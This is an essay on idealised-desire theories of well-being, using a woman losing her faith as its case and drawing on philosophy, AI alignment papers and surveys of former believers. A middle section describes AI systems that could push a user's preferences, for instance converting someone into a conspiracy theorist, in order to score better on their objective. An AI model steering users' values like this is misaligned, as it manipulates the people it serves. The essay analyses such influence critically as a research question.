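David Enoch asks why people who base value on desire should idealise. We put fresh batteries in a watch because there is a correct time for it to show. If the time were whatever the watch showed, any reading would be correct. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, replies that the extra information from idealising gives people an accurate idea of what they are choosing between. He compares this to a test of someone's favourite ice cream, in which the taster cleans her palate between flavours, is equally hungry for each, and tries them in different orders. The people running the test don't need to have a correct answer in mind.

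This is a good reply to Enoch, but the test works because tasting one flavour hardly changes the taster. If she permanently preferred whichever flavour she tried first, varying the order would only show that she had no favourite to discover.

### Lives that no single adviser could compare

Sobel argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that the full-information approach was unworkable. One of his objections is that the adviser's outlook also changes over time, so an informed Ruth at forty and an informed Ruth at fifty might give conflicting advice. Picking one of them seems arbitrary, and combining their advice requires some way to weigh one Ruth's preferences against the other's.

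Sobel also objects that people have to live some lives in order to judge them, and that living one can make a person unable to experience another without bias. Suppose informed Ruth needs to know what it is like to live as a contented nun and as a cheerful unbeliever who has never prayed. If she lives as the nun first, she starts her second life with memories of the convent, which a lifelong unbeliever wouldn't have. Reversing the order would mean entering the convent with a sceptic's memories, so she can't experience both lives as the people who really lead them do.

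Sobel considers amnesia as a solution. Ruth lives one life, forgets it, lives the next, and gets all her memories back at the end. The lives no longer affect each other, but the Ruth who remembers them all has her own outlook. Remembering years of devotion from that outlook may be very different from having been devout, so she could still misjudge them. Sobel adds that the process might drive her insane. One could require the adviser to be sane, but perhaps nobody similar enough to Ruth to speak for her would still be sane afterwards.

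His last objection is that an adviser who has known much better lives might think Ruth would be better off dead. People sometimes feel this way after a severe brain injury, because they compare their lives with what they had before.

In reply, crazy88 and the co-author suggest a parliament, an idea borrowed from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A computer would simulate many versions of Ruth, starting from different ages and developing along different paths, and some of them would vote and trade over what to do. This deals with the conflicting voices, and nobody needs amnesia because each member lives only one life. The two writers admit that the members may still have a low opinion of the original Ruth. The members may also misjudge lives they haven't lived, but the writers think this could be acceptable because the parliament only has to give an AI a reasonably accurate idea of what is good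 for Ruth, not define it.

The parliament is a reasonable reply to the objection that nobody could compare the lives. But it gives a single answer only because someone has chosen its members and voting rules. If versions of Ruth who left the church before thirty held half the seats, it might vote differently than if they held a tenth.

### An adviser who has become someone else

Connie Rosati raised two related objections in 1995, which Norlin (1995) explains in a review. First, people may not care what their informed selves want. For example, a woman might freely tell her friends about their faults. Her informed self, acting as her adviser, has to know how this feels to the friends, which takes empathy the woman may lack. The adviser wants her to stop, but that may not move her, just as someone who hates chocolate wouldn't be moved by an imaginary self who loves it. Second, an adviser who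 could fully appreciate both a sympathetic life and an obtuse one would have to be so changeable that she had no personality of her own with which to prefer either.

Norlin replies that the trouble comes from requiring the adviser to know everything. One could instead require only everything the person is capable of knowing. This would make informed Ruth much less strange, because she could read the history of her church and talk to people who have left it without having to live as a nun. It is less clear that this gives one answer, because what Ruth is capable of understanding depends partly on what she has already learned and felt.

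Rosati wasn't sure how much her point about caring proved. According to Shemmer, she allowed that an informed self might have authority without being the same person in the ordinary sense, provided its viewpoint addresses the concerns that made us want advice. Beaulieu (1997) adds that a person's ideals about who to become are already part of what motivates her. If Ruth has always wanted to follow the evidence wherever it leads, she might accept advice from a version of herself who left the church because of it, but she might not if she has always wanted to be faithful.

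Shemmer discusses a case much closer to Ruth's. A person's informed self converts to a religion, which the facts permit but don't require, and then wants the original self to convert too. Shemmer thinks it would be unreasonable for the original self to convert just because he has heard about this wish. Shemmer therefore limits what an adviser may want for someone to things the person could reasonably accept on learning that the adviser wants them. The person, or at least someone they have reason to trust, must also be able to see the justification.

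A warning that a glass contains petrol meets this condition, because the person already wants to stay alive. A recommendation to try vanilla ice cream doesn't if its only basis is that the adviser tasted some and liked it. Shemmer argues that the tasting caused the adviser's preference but gives the other person no reason to share it, unless vanilla serves some goal they have or ought to have.

Suppose informed Ruth has lost her faith. Under this rule, she could tell the actual Ruth that the mission hospital Ruth supports closed years ago, since Ruth wants her money to treat patients. She couldn't advise Ruth to give up worship merely because she now finds it empty. The rule makes the advice more determinate by excluding matters on which informed selves differ only in temperament, but it also excludes a lot of what a loss of faith changes. Shemmer concludes that even this version, the best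 he can find, doesn't match our ordinary idea of well-being, since most people would say that vanilla might be good for someone who has never tried it.

### Experiences that change the person who judges them

The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it changes a person in ways they could not have grasped beforehand. It may teach them something that can only be learned through the experience, and it may also change what they value. Having a child often does both. In the standard theory of rational choice, people estimate how likely each outcome is and how much they would value it. Someone deciding whether to have a child can't fully imagine the outcome, and the values they use to decide may change once they become a parent.

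Blanchard and Paul, in *Transformative Experience and the Problem of Religious Disagreement*, apply this to gaining and losing faith. They imagine a sceptic whose religious friend tells him that he can't judge the evidence for God until he opens himself to God through religious practice. The sceptic will read theological arguments but won't take up the practice, because he worries it would turn him into someone who found the evidence convincing whether or not God exists, and whose values he can't accept now. Blanchard and Paul think his refusal may be reasonable, and that a believer may have the same reason not to enter fully into a sceptic's way of life.

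Blanchard and Paul distinguish two kinds of conversion. Someone who has never heard the arguments for God may learn them, convert, and rightly say that she knows more than before. But someone else may come to see the same facts differently and be unable to return to her old outlook to compare the two. Blanchard and Paul argue that her former self is then like an equally capable person who disagrees with her. Philosophers who think people may keep their views in such disagreements should let her keep hers, while those who think people should move towards each other's views should want her to be less confident.

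If Ruth's loss of faith is of this second kind, we learn very little from her later approval of it, because she would presumably also have approved of keeping her faith if she had kept it. Blanchard and Paul discuss Daniel Garber's similar worry about Pascal's wager, in which a person takes up religious practice in the hope of coming to believe. The practice may produce belief even if there is no God, and the new believer could not tell whether this had happened. Garber advises the believer to go on believing but to be very careful about acting on the belief when the stakes are high. By the same reasoning, Ruth could stop believing and still wait a few years before making a large decision that only an unbeliever would make.

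In reply, Helen De Cruz points out that most conversions are gradual, which might let a person compare each stage with the one before, though small steps can still add up to a change the person would have refused to make all at once. She also argues that a convert knows, as her former self did not, that her beliefs can change. Blanchard and Paul answer that the convert could have known this before converting, and that it doesn't help someone who is still deciding.

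Le Poidevin (2021), in *Religious Conversion and Loss of Faith*, examines three philosophers' accounts of how their outlook changed. He asks whether the old and new outlooks were incommensurable, meaning that the person had no neutral standpoint from which to compare them. He finds something like this in the shifts away from atheism or humanism, but not necessarily in a loss of faith. This makes some sense, because a former believer, unlike a lifelong unbeliever, can remember what it was like to pray. But the evidence is thin, because only one of the three accounts, Anthony Kenny's, describes a loss of faith.

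A different reply is that Paul's problem arises for people who try to imagine their own future. A forecaster could study thousands of people like Ruth without imagining their experiences, and might predict her later values quite accurately. So the argument doesn't show that Ruth has more than one possible endpoint. But if she does, the argument means we can't choose between them in one obvious way, by asking whether the later Ruth is glad of what happened.

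### Many ways to idealise

If Ruth's values were written down somewhere in her brain, separately from her beliefs, a helper could read them, correct her beliefs and work out what she should do without needing an idealised self. Real people's values are a tangle rather than a separate record, and idealisation is attractive because it is supposed to sort them out. But then the helper can't judge a method of idealisation by whether it preserves Ruth's real values, because the method determines which values those are.

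Full information could leave Ruth's beliefs in conflict, even though it is the obvious candidate if we choose a method without consulting her. Suppose she believes that a vow is binding and also that nobody should have to stay in a miserable marriage. She could know everything about marriage and still have to decide which belief should take priority. If reflection means balancing general principles against particular feelings, someone has to decide how much weight each gets, because the facts don't determine it.

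Another option is to use the method Ruth herself prefers. She might want to pray about hard questions with her pastor, but she also teaches her pupils to check what they hear against other sources. If she has both habits, she hasn't chosen between them. If she did name a single method, she might want to take it back after seeing where it led, which a rule that treated her choice as final would not allow.

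The helper could instead use the method that an idealised Ruth would choose, but this is circular, and too many methods would pass. Ruth might well recommend pastors if she had thought things over with her pastor, or sceptics if she had read them for ten years. Even a brainwashed Ruth could be grateful for the brainwashing. A panel of other Ruths could check each step, but the panel would need checking too.

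The best reply is that most sensible methods of idealising a person may give roughly the same answers, so the choice between them would hardly matter. It would also not be a serious problem if some questions had no answer, just as some men are clearly bald even though no exact number of hairs separates them from everyone else. If nearly every informed Ruth would still want her pupils to be safe and her husband not to be humiliated, a helper could act on those wishes and not on the ones that vary.

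This seems right, but it turns a philosophical question into an empirical one about how far the different methods agree. They may agree mostly on things Ruth already wants, which she hardly needs an extrapolation to find. They are less likely to agree on whether she would stay married or keep giving to the church.

### A small model of path dependence

Learning the same things in a different order can change the values a person ends up with, even if each step is ordinary. Suppose Ruth has begun to doubt her faith, and two people talk to her. Her sister argues that she has obligations to the community that raised her, whether or not God exists. Her colleague argues that churches teach people to feel indebted because it keeps them giving. A score measures how much weight Ruth gives to those obligations compared with her own plans, with 0 meaning equal weight. Her sister's argument raises the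 score by 5 times Ruth's trust in her sister, and her colleague's argument lowers it by 5 times Ruth's trust in the colleague. Ruth starts with a score of 0 and a trust of 0.8 in each of them.

If Ruth's trust never changes, the arguments move her up 4 and down 4, and she ends at 0 whichever speaker she hears first. But the sister also says that the colleague enjoys talking people out of churches, and the colleague says that the sister has given the church too many years to admit a mistake. Suppose each remark lowers Ruth's trust in its target by three quarters of her trust in the speaker.

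If the sister speaks first, the score rises to 4, and Ruth's trust in her colleague falls to 0.8 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.2. His argument then moves her down by only 5 × 0.2 = 1, and she ends at 3. If the colleague speaks first, she ends at −3. She hears the same arguments and remarks both times, but in one case she puts the community first and in the other her own plans.

Ruth might correct this by thinking again. In the first case, her trust in her colleague was only 0.2 when she heard the colleague's remark about her sister, so her trust in her sister is now 0.8 − 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.65. If she weighs both arguments again, her score is 5 × 0.65 − 5 × 0.2 = 2.25. But she distrusted her colleague because of what her sister said, and she now trusts her sister less, so she should revise that judgement too. Another round brings her score to about 1.27, the next to about 0.71, and further rounds bring it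 closer to 0. If her colleague had spoken first, her score would approach 0 from the other side, so with enough rounds the order stops mattering.

Now suppose the remarks are a little more damaging, so that each lowers her trust in its target by as much as she trusts the speaker. If her sister speaks first, her trust in her colleague falls to zero. Nothing he says then has any effect, including what he says about her sister, so she stays at 4 however often she reconsiders.

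| Damage from each remark | Who speaks first | After one argument | After both | After endless reconsideration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three quarters of trust in the speaker | Sister | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Three quarters of trust in the speaker | Colleague | −4 | −3 | 0 |
| All of trust in the speaker | Sister | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| All of trust in the speaker | Colleague | −4 | −4 | −4 |

Even an ideal reasoner who heard everything before judging any of it could reach more than one answer in the second case. Ruth could consistently trust her sister at 0.8 and her colleague at 0, the other way round, or both at 0.4, because each pair fits everything she has heard.

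Probability theory offers a stricter solution. A reasoner who started with settled views about how reliable each speaker would be in every possible circumstance, and who updated correctly on the evidence, would reach the same conclusion after hearing the speakers in either order. The real Ruth doesn't have such views, so someone else would have to supply them for an idealised Ruth.

The numbers are invented, and experiments would be needed to find out how much the order of conversations affects real people. But the model shows that whether reflection converges can depend on a fairly small fact about a person, in this case how easily one acquaintance can discredit another. It also shows why the length of the extrapolation matters. In the milder case, a helper who stopped after both conversations would get a different answer about Ruth depending on which came first, while one who waited long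 enough would get the same answer either way.

### Rules for preferences that change

Some AI alignment researchers have stopped looking for a single endpoint and ask what an AI should do when a person's preferences change, perhaps because of the AI. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. When she later orders it to get her some, it isn't obvious which instruction it should follow.

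They extend a standard model of decision-making. In the usual version, one fixed function R scores everything that happens. In theirs, the score also depends on θ, the person's state of mind, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions, and which the AI's actions can change. If θ₀ is the state of mind at the start and θₜ the one at step t, two natural goals for the AI are

initial preferences: maximise the sum over t of R(θ₀, what happens at t)

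real-time preferences: maximise the sum over t of R(θₜ, what happens at t).

A third possibility is to judge everything by the person's final state of mind. If one policy is best by the standards of every state of mind the person could reach, there is no need to choose among those standards. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no such policy exists.

Carroll and colleagues' main example is Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. He doesn't want to see them at first, but would if he became a conspiracy theorist. The first exposure scores −100 because the original Bob hates it, and each later one scores +100 because the new Bob likes it. A system that maximises his real-time preferences over more than two steps will therefore always convert him. One that follows his initial preferences won't show him any conspiracy theories, but if he is already a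 conspiracy theorist when it starts, it will keep him one, which they call lock-in.

Judging by later approval has problems too. In another of their examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, and his assistant could motivate him to become one. But if he became a poet, he would dislike the life and no longer want to be one.

Carroll and colleagues also note that the mathematics alone may not be enough to identify the right policy. Changing the story in Bob's example while keeping all the numbers could make the AI's influence seem desirable. The same numbers could describe an assistant that talks Ruth out of her faith, which one reader might see as a rescue and another as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible goals for an AI and find that each one either encourages some undesirable influence or is too cautious to be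 useful. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people often help friends through changes in their preferences without a theory of how to do it.

*Constructive Alignment* responds with several limits on what an AI may do while it tries to improve someone's life. The person's later self must approve, and there are limits on how far and how fast the AI may shift the person's preferences compared with how they would have developed otherwise. The paper leaves this baseline partly open, since it might be no intervention in some settings and a human tutor in others. The AI must also not make people's factual errors worse, and may help correct them where the evidence is reliable. When it is very unsure what someone wants, it should put more weight on keeping their options open, as Yudkowsky also recommended for cases of high spread.

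These limits are partly meant to separate genuine changes of mind from changes that someone has imposed. They work best when the influence is crude. If an assistant misleads Ruth about her church's finances, it breaks the rule about facts. If it truthfully answers her questions about biblical history and she stops believing, it has followed that rule but may have changed her preferences more than any lie would. It is harder to say whether the assistant may tell her outright that there is no God. Whether God exists is a factual question rather than a moral one, but people disagree about what counts as reliable evidence.

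### A bequest and three later selves

Ruth, now sixty, wants to leave her house to her church. She asks an AI assistant to write the will, together with a contract in which she promises the church never to change it. The assistant can forecast her views in ten years' time. There is a 60% chance that she will have left the church quietly and will want her children to have the house. There is a 30% chance that she will still believe and still want the church to have it. And there is a 10% chance that she will have left in anger and will want it to go to a food bank. Suppose that the three later Ruths would score the possible bequests like this, out of 100:

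| Later self | Chance | Church | Children | Food bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left quietly | 60% | 40 | 100 | 90 |
| Still believes | 30% | 100 | 30 | 80 |
| Left in anger | 10% | 0 | 60 | 100 |

If the assistant follows Ruth's present preferences, it writes both documents and the church gets the house. If it follows her most probable later self, the children get it. If it maximises the average score, weighted by the probability of each later self, the food bank gets it, with 88 points against 75 for the children and 54 for the church. The later Ruth who ranks the food bank first has only a one in ten chance of emerging, but the other two possible later Ruths like it nearly as much as their own first choices.

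The average assumes that a point means the same to each version of Ruth. If the Ruth who left quietly cared four times as strongly as the others, and the assistant weighted her scores accordingly, the children would win. crazy88 and the co-author note that it is unclear how to compare one person's preferences at different times.

A parliament could favour the children or the food bank, depending on its voting rule. If each possible Ruth has seats in proportion to her probability and a simple majority decides, the children get the house. If the members must instead draw lots unless they all agree, each Ruth's chance of getting her first choice equals her share of the seats. The Ruth who left quietly would then expect 81 points from the draw, the believer 56 and the angry Ruth 46. Each would do better if they all agreed on the food bank.

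The rule about later approval in *Constructive Alignment* limits how dissatisfied the later self may be. Suppose the assistant measures dissatisfaction by how far the bequest falls short of her first choice. If it allows a gap of 25 points, the food bank is acceptable to all three. If it allows only 5, the food bank is acceptable in 10% of cases and the children in 60%, so the children become the safer choice. The paper doesn't specify how large a gap to allow, so the rule alone doesn't determine who gets the house.

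Carroll and colleagues also consider a rule under which the AI may act only if the result is at least as good as inaction by the standards of every state of mind the person could reach. Each of the three bequests is some later Ruth's favourite, so any change would be worse by the standards of at least one of them. The assistant must then leave her existing will in place, even if she signed it at twenty-five and has forgotten about it. *Constructive Alignment* criticises the rule for this kind of excessive caution.

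An assistant that aims to satisfy the later Ruth could also try to change the odds of each outcome. Under the current forecast, its best option is leaving the house to the food bank, which scores 88 on average. Leaving it to the church would score 100 if the assistant could ensure that Ruth kept her faith, and leaving it to her children would score 100 if it could ensure that she left the faith quietly. The assistant would therefore have a reason to push her towards either outcome, with no preference between them. A limit on influence would rule out most of this, but the assistant would still have to decide what to tell her if she asked about biblical history.

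The assistant could keep Ruth's options open by writing an ordinary will and leaving out the contract. She could then change her mind as often as she likes, and the forecast would matter much less. She still has to name a beneficiary in case she dies next year. If she does, none of the three later selves will exist, which is a good reason to name the church. The contract is harder to justify, because only the rule that follows her present preferences supports it, and she would want to break it in 70% of the forecast futures.

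## Surveys comparing former believers with current believers and people never religious

The forecast in the will example used invented probabilities. A real forecaster would start with people who have already left a religion. Much of what psychologists know about these people's values comes from surveys that question them only once, after they have left. Nobody recorded what they valued as believers, so researchers compare them with current believers and people who were never religious.

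### The three-group design

Dolan (2023), in *New study identifies another key difference between religious “nones” and religious “dones”*, reports that participants in the main surveys sorted themselves into groups by choosing one of three statements: one for people who currently identify as religious, one for people who never have, and "I was formerly religious, but no longer identify as religious". The comparison uses current believers to approximate what former believers used to be like, and never-religious people to show what someone with no religious past is like.

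Suppose believers, former believers and people who were never religious rate how much respect people owe to authority on a scale from 1 to 5, and that believers average 4 and never-religious people average 2. If former believers also average 2, their religion seems to have had no lasting effect on this value. If they average 4, leaving seems to have changed nothing. An average of 3 would fit what researchers call a stairstep pattern, which the residue hypothesis predicts. Former believers could also average below 2, if leaving turned them against what their church had taught. Political views seem to follow this last pattern. *Religious Dones Become More Politically Liberal After Leaving Religion* (2025) reports that former believers are more liberal than believers and, in the pooled samples, more liberal than never-religious people too.

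In the John Templeton Foundation's *Here's how religion imprints us even when we walk away*, the Hope College psychologist Daryl Van Tongeren, who led much of this research, gives three reasons to expect a residue of religion in people who leave it. Religion teaches people a way of thinking that is hard to shake, it gives them habits, and many who leave keep their religious friends. He knows people who have left religion but still pause before a meal, as if waiting for someone to say a blessing.

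Someone extrapolating Ruth's wishes would give these reasons different weight. A pause before dinner is very weak evidence of what she wants. If she keeps her church friends and still sounds like them, that could end when she moves to another town. Only the way of thinking looks much like a surviving value, and she might want to be rid of it once she noticed it.

### Helpfulness, money and time

Van Tongeren, DeWall and colleagues (2021), in *Religious residue*, first surveyed 3,071 people in the United States, the Netherlands and Hong Kong, chosen as a religious Western society, a secular Western one and an Eastern one. About 21% had left a religion. Participants described their religious beliefs and practices, rated how helpful they were to others, and answered questions about whether they wanted everyone in a group to do well or aimed for their own success. On every measure, believers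 scored highest, former believers came next and never-religious people scored lowest, and this order held in all three places.

People's opinions of their own helpfulness are weak evidence, so the researchers added two tests of behaviour to a second survey, which they preregistered by publishing their plan in advance. The survey had 1,626 participants from the same places, in three groups of about equal size. Participants could give part of their payment to Save the Children and could offer between 5 and 15 minutes for an extra questionnaire. Believers gave more money than former believers, who gave more than never-religious people. Among those who agreed to the extra questionnaire, believers offered more minutes than either of the other groups, so former believers resembled believers less on this measure.

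Three group averages can form a stairstep even when they are close together. With about 540 people in each group, a gap of roughly 0.12 standard deviations (the standard deviation measures how widely scores vary around their average) is enough to pass the usual test of statistical significance. If scores follow a bell curve, a gap that small means that a randomly chosen former believer would outscore a randomly chosen never-religious person about 53% of the time, so a statistically significant stairstep can be almost useless for guessing what one person is like.

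Young (2020), in *People who have lost their religion show “residues” of religious past*, raises a further problem. Participants in both surveys stated their religious identity first, which may have reminded believers and former believers how religious people ought to behave. Van Tongeren replies that participants answered so many different questions that this is unlikely to matter. Young isn't convinced, and the worry is reasonable, since 44% of Americans in a 2019 survey said that people must believe in God to be moral. It is less clear that a reminder of religion would make former believers more generous. Some left religion because they disliked how religious people behaved, and a reminder might make them less generous. Researchers could settle this by asking half the participants about religion at the end.

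The third part of the research instead used an annual survey of registered voters in New Zealand, with 31,604 participants between 2009 and 2017. Because it surveyed the same people repeatedly, the researchers could observe some of them leaving religion. Religious people were about twice as likely to volunteer as non-religious people, but those who lost their religion from one year to the next were much more likely to keep volunteering than to stop. Van Tongeren and colleagues count this continued volunteering as residue.

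The apparent residue of religion may just be the tendency of volunteers to keep volunteering. Suppose 100 religious volunteers leave their religion in a given year, and 80 of them still volunteer the next. This would not be evidence of a residue if 80 out of 100 never-religious volunteers also continued from one year to the next. Young similarly objects that people may see themselves as volunteers whether or not they are religious. A year is also a short time. Someone who leaves a church in March might still be serving at its soup kitchen in December because nobody else knows how to run the kitchen.

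*Philanthropic Giving and Volunteering Among Religious Disaffiliates* (2024) uses the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey, to compare people who were religious at 16 and later left with people who stayed. Those who left gave less to charity, gave less often and were less likely to have volunteered recently. These results fit former believers falling between current believers and people never religious, but they would also fit a complete loss of religious generosity, because a comparison with people who stayed cannot show whether any of it remains.

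### Five moral foundations

Two surveys, with 312 and 957 participants, gave the moral foundations questionnaire to all three groups. *Religious Identity and Morality* (2021) reports that in both surveys, believers supported the five foundations most, followed by former believers and then people who were never religious. Two of the researchers wrote in The Conversation that fairness was an exception, with former believers supporting it about as much as people who had stayed religious.

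The results were rather different in a larger survey of a single church, the B. H. Roberts Foundation's *2023 Current and Former Latter-day Saint Survey* (2024). Researchers sent postcards to nearly 80,000 households in areas with many Latter-day Saints, advertised on Facebook, and received answers from 2,625 current and 1,183 former members. They had no never-religious group, so they compared both groups with Americans of different political views. On most moral foundations, former members resembled the average liberal. They valued loyalty even less than liberals do, as two people who worked on the data point out in Deseret News' *Applying moral foundations theory to current and former Latter-day Saints*.

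| Foundation | Three-group research | Former Latter-day Saints |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Former believers in the middle | High, close to liberals |
| Fairness | Former believers level with believers | High, close to liberals |
| Loyalty | Former believers in the middle | Low, below liberals |
| Authority | Former believers in the middle | Low, close to liberals |
| Purity | Former believers in the middle | Low, close to liberals |

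The two columns have different comparison groups, so they don't strictly contradict each other. Never-religious Americans might value loyalty even less than former members do. But the former members' low loyalty scores count at least somewhat against the idea that people generally keep some of their religion's morality after leaving. People who have broken with a close-knit church may come to distrust loyalty, or people who never cared much about loyalty may find it easier to leave. The sample could also be misleading, because former members who have lost interest in the church probably ignored a survey about it.

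The same survey contains a hint that leaving may not be what matters most. About 19% of current members belonged to a cluster the researchers call "selective". They attend less, and only a third say they know that God exists, compared with 86% of other members. On every moral foundation except purity, they scored much like the average former member. Some current members therefore already have a moral outlook typical of people who have left, though a one-time survey can't show how many of them will leave. The researchers list the timing of the moral shift as an open question.

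The choice of questionnaire may matter too. *Morality, Spirituality, and Residual Religion* (2026), a conference-style poster with less detail than a full paper, describes a survey of 1,304 American adults. It used the Morality as Cooperation Questionnaire, which measures how much people value several forms of cooperation, such as helping family, being brave for a group and deferring to superiors. The researchers expected believers to score highest on these three and former believers' scores to fall over time. They found no significant differences between believers, former believers and people who were never religious.

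The poster presents this as a failure of the residue hypothesis, but former believers can't score between believers and never-religious people when those two groups score alike. Such a result would be more useful to Ruth than a residue. If people with and without a religion care equally about their families, we would expect her to go on caring about hers. This is only one poster, though, and groups with equal averages could still contain people whose values changed a great deal in opposite directions.

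### Beliefs and purchases that linger

Some former believers keep part of their religion. Van Tongeren, Brady and colleagues (2024) found in *To Hell With the Devil*, a preregistered study of 925 people, that former believers were more inclined than never-religious people to believe in hell and the devil. Traces of these beliefs remained even in former believers who no longer believed in God. People who held these beliefs were also more superstitious, saw more patterns where there were none, and were more likely to do things that religions forbid, which is surprising if fear of hell is expected to deter such behavior.

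The surveys define former believers by what they call themselves, so many respondents have given up a religious identity but still hold some religious beliefs. In the B. H. Roberts survey, about 29% of former Latter-day Saints said they knew that God exists or tended to believe it, and according to Deseret News about 26% prayed at least once a week. These remaining beliefs make it harder to tell whether values survive a loss of belief. If Ruth leaves her church and still gives to the poor, the reason may be a slight fear of hell left over from her faith. Extrapolating to an idealised Ruth with full knowledge would presumably remove her belief in both God and hell (if neither exists), so her generosity could disappear even though the real Ruth's did not.

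In *No Longer Religious, but Still Spending Money Religiously*, DeWall and Van Tongeren (2022) measured what people want more concretely, by asking 2,214 participants across three studies how much they would pay for religious and secular products. Believers would pay the most for religious products, former believers less and never-religious people the least. But former believers, like never-religious people, preferred secular products to religious ones. The residue of their religion was only a weaker dislike of religious goods, or perhaps a weaker indifference to them.

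DeWall and Van Tongeren also found that taking part in religious rituals and spending time with religious people statistically accounted for the residue. If Ruth leaves her religion but still goes to church with her sister at Christmas, she may buy a nativity set because her sister is visiting. She would have no use for one if she spent Christmas with her atheist colleague. On this reading, the residue depends partly on the company a person keeps after leaving. The influence could also run the other way, since people who still like religious things may look for religious friends.

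The pattern also varies between groups. *Examining the Religious Residue Among Racial-Ethnically Diverse Sexual Minorities* (Todd, Watanabe and Blackburn, 2026), a preregistered study of 2,967 gay, lesbian, bisexual and other non-heterosexual Americans, found little evidence of a stairstep in religious beliefs, behaviour and attitudes. The differences between believers, former believers and never-religious people varied with ethnicity and gender. Strain between religion and sexuality helped explain the differences, but involvement in the LGBT community did not. The study measured religion rather than morality, so it doesn't directly undermine the research on moral foundations. It does suggest that people whose religion condemned them may keep less of it than people who drifted away on good terms.

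Who hides their religious views also varies by country. Cameron Mackey, Van Tongeren and Kimberly Rios reanalysed the samples of 3,071 and 1,626 people to study this, and Dolan describes the results. In the United States, former believers felt less belonging than never-religious people and were more likely to keep their views private. In Hong Kong, both groups hid their views more than believers did. Mackey suggests that American former believers still have religious people around them, while in Hong Kong anyone without a religion may stand apart from customs such as visits to ancestral shrines.

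### Who counts as a former believer

The three-group design uses today's believers to estimate what former believers were like before they left, though former believers may never have resembled them. If the people who leave already averaged 3 on respect for authority when they belonged, their score hasn't changed, and their position between the other two groups reflects who leaves rather than any effect of leaving.

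Many former believers probably were never very religious. Only 20% of those in *Morality, Spirituality, and Residual Religion* said they had once been deeply committed to their religion's beliefs and practices. That figure relies on memory, and people who have left may play down how much they once believed. Even so, these surveys shouldn't be read as mostly about people like Ruth. A nominal member might have scored 2.5 while in church and still score 2.5 today. If the believers' average is 4 and the never-religious average is 2, this person seems to have moved three quarters of the way from the first to the second, though they have only stopped identifying as religious.

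Former members of one church can also differ from each other about as much as believers differ from unbelievers. *Latter-day Saint Trends in the United States* identifies four types among 527 adults who grew up in the church and left it, based on their beliefs, attitudes and reasons for leaving. The types make up 22%, 32%, 36% and 10% of the sample. People in the 22% group mostly left because they moved house or found membership inconvenient, and they still tend to believe that Jesus is the Son of God. People in the 10% group reject that belief and give no importance to religion or spirituality. The groups also differ politically, with 47% of the 22% group calling themselves conservative and 51% of the 10% group calling themselves liberal. The statistical method will divide people into types even if they vary by degrees, so the borders between the groups may be somewhat artificial. But an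 average over all 527 would hide the differences between people who changed churches after a move and committed atheists.

Former believers' scores also vary with time since leaving. An average of 3 might combine people who left last year and still score 4 with people who left decades ago and now score 2. Surveys that follow people over time suggest that some residue fades. If it fades completely, the middle step is temporary, and a person would move past it during the fifty years of growing up that Yudkowsky imagines.

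Upbringing is harder to separate from religion. Ruth may have learned to visit lonely neighbours from her parents, who might have taught her this even if they had never gone to church. Never-religious people mostly grew up in other kinds of household, so some of what looks like religious residue may come from how people's parents raised them. Van Tongeren and colleagues did ask how much religious behaviour people saw as children, but a religious home can also be a kind one, and it is difficult to tell which of these still influences someone as an adult.

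### What an average of 3 can mean

Even if none of these problems existed, and former believers had once been exactly like today's believers, their average would still not show how individuals had changed. An average of 3 could mean that everyone moved from 4 to 3, or that half of them moved from 4 to 2 while the rest stayed at 4. A forecast of 3 for Ruth would be right in the first case but off by one point in the second, whichever half she belonged to.

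Researchers can use the spread of scores among former believers to check whether they all changed by a similar amount. Suppose believers and never-religious people each have a standard deviation of 1. If every believer who left dropped by one point, the standard deviation among former believers would still be 1. If half of them dropped by two points and the rest didn't change, it would rise to √(1² + 1²), or about 1.41. An unusually wide spread among former believers suggests that some stayed close to their old scores and others moved far from them.

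Researchers who measured negative religious beliefs, of the kind that includes hell and the devil, in about 840 adults published the figures needed for a rough version of this check:

| Group | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Believers | 3.42 | 0.93 |
| Former believers | 2.07 | 0.86 |
| Never-religious people | 1.87 | 0.91 |

Former believers score only 0.20 above never-religious people, which is 13% of the 1.55 gap between never-religious people and current believers. The difference is statistically significant, but a former believer would outscore a never-religious person only about 56% of the time. The scores don't fit a simple split in which 13% of former believers kept the beliefs of current believers and the other 87% became just like never-religious people. That split could produce the same average, but the standard deviation would be about 1.05. The actual figure is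 0.86, slightly lower than in either of the other groups.

This is some evidence for a general decline, but it concerns belief in things like hell, and values may change differently. It is also a weaker guide to how Ruth will change than it might seem, because different individual changes can produce the same group scores. Suppose two believers score 5 and 3. If each drops by a point, they end at 4 and 2. If the first falls to 2 and the second rises to 4, the pair has the same average and spread, but one believer has lost three points and the other has gained one.

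To tell these cases apart, researchers need the standard deviation of the individual changes, which is 0 when both people drop by a point and 2 when they change places. A one-time survey cannot provide it, however large the sample or detailed the report, because it records only one score for each person. Researchers have to survey people while they still believe and survey the same people again after some have left.

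## Panel studies of values before and after people leave religion

A panel study questions the same people repeatedly. Much of the research on values after leaving religion uses one panel, the National Study of Youth and Religion, which surveyed a representative sample of young Americans four times over 10 or 11 years, from adolescence to their mid-to-late twenties. *The values of religious nones, dones, and sacralized Americans* (Schwadel, Hardy and colleagues, 2021) uses this panel to compare the Schwartz values of people who had kept a religion, left one, joined one or never had one.

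### Which values stayed close to believers'

Tradition, conformity, security, benevolence and universalism make up the socially focused half of Schwartz's circle. Believers valued all of these except universalism more than former believers and never-religious people did. Former believers valued tradition, conformity and security significantly less than believers did, but significantly more than people who had never been religious. Benevolence showed a similar pattern, but according to The Conversation the gap between former believers and never-religious people was not statistically significant.

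Schwadel and colleagues conclude that on tradition, conformity and security, former believers resembled believers more than never-religious people did. If believers average 4 and never-religious people 2, this would be true whether former believers averaged 3.8 or 2.2. Two of the researchers go further in The Conversation and write that former believers' values are nearer to those of religious Americans than to those of other non-religious Americans. If Ruth were at 3.8, a helper could carry on more or less as before, while at 2.2 most of what her religion had added would be gone.

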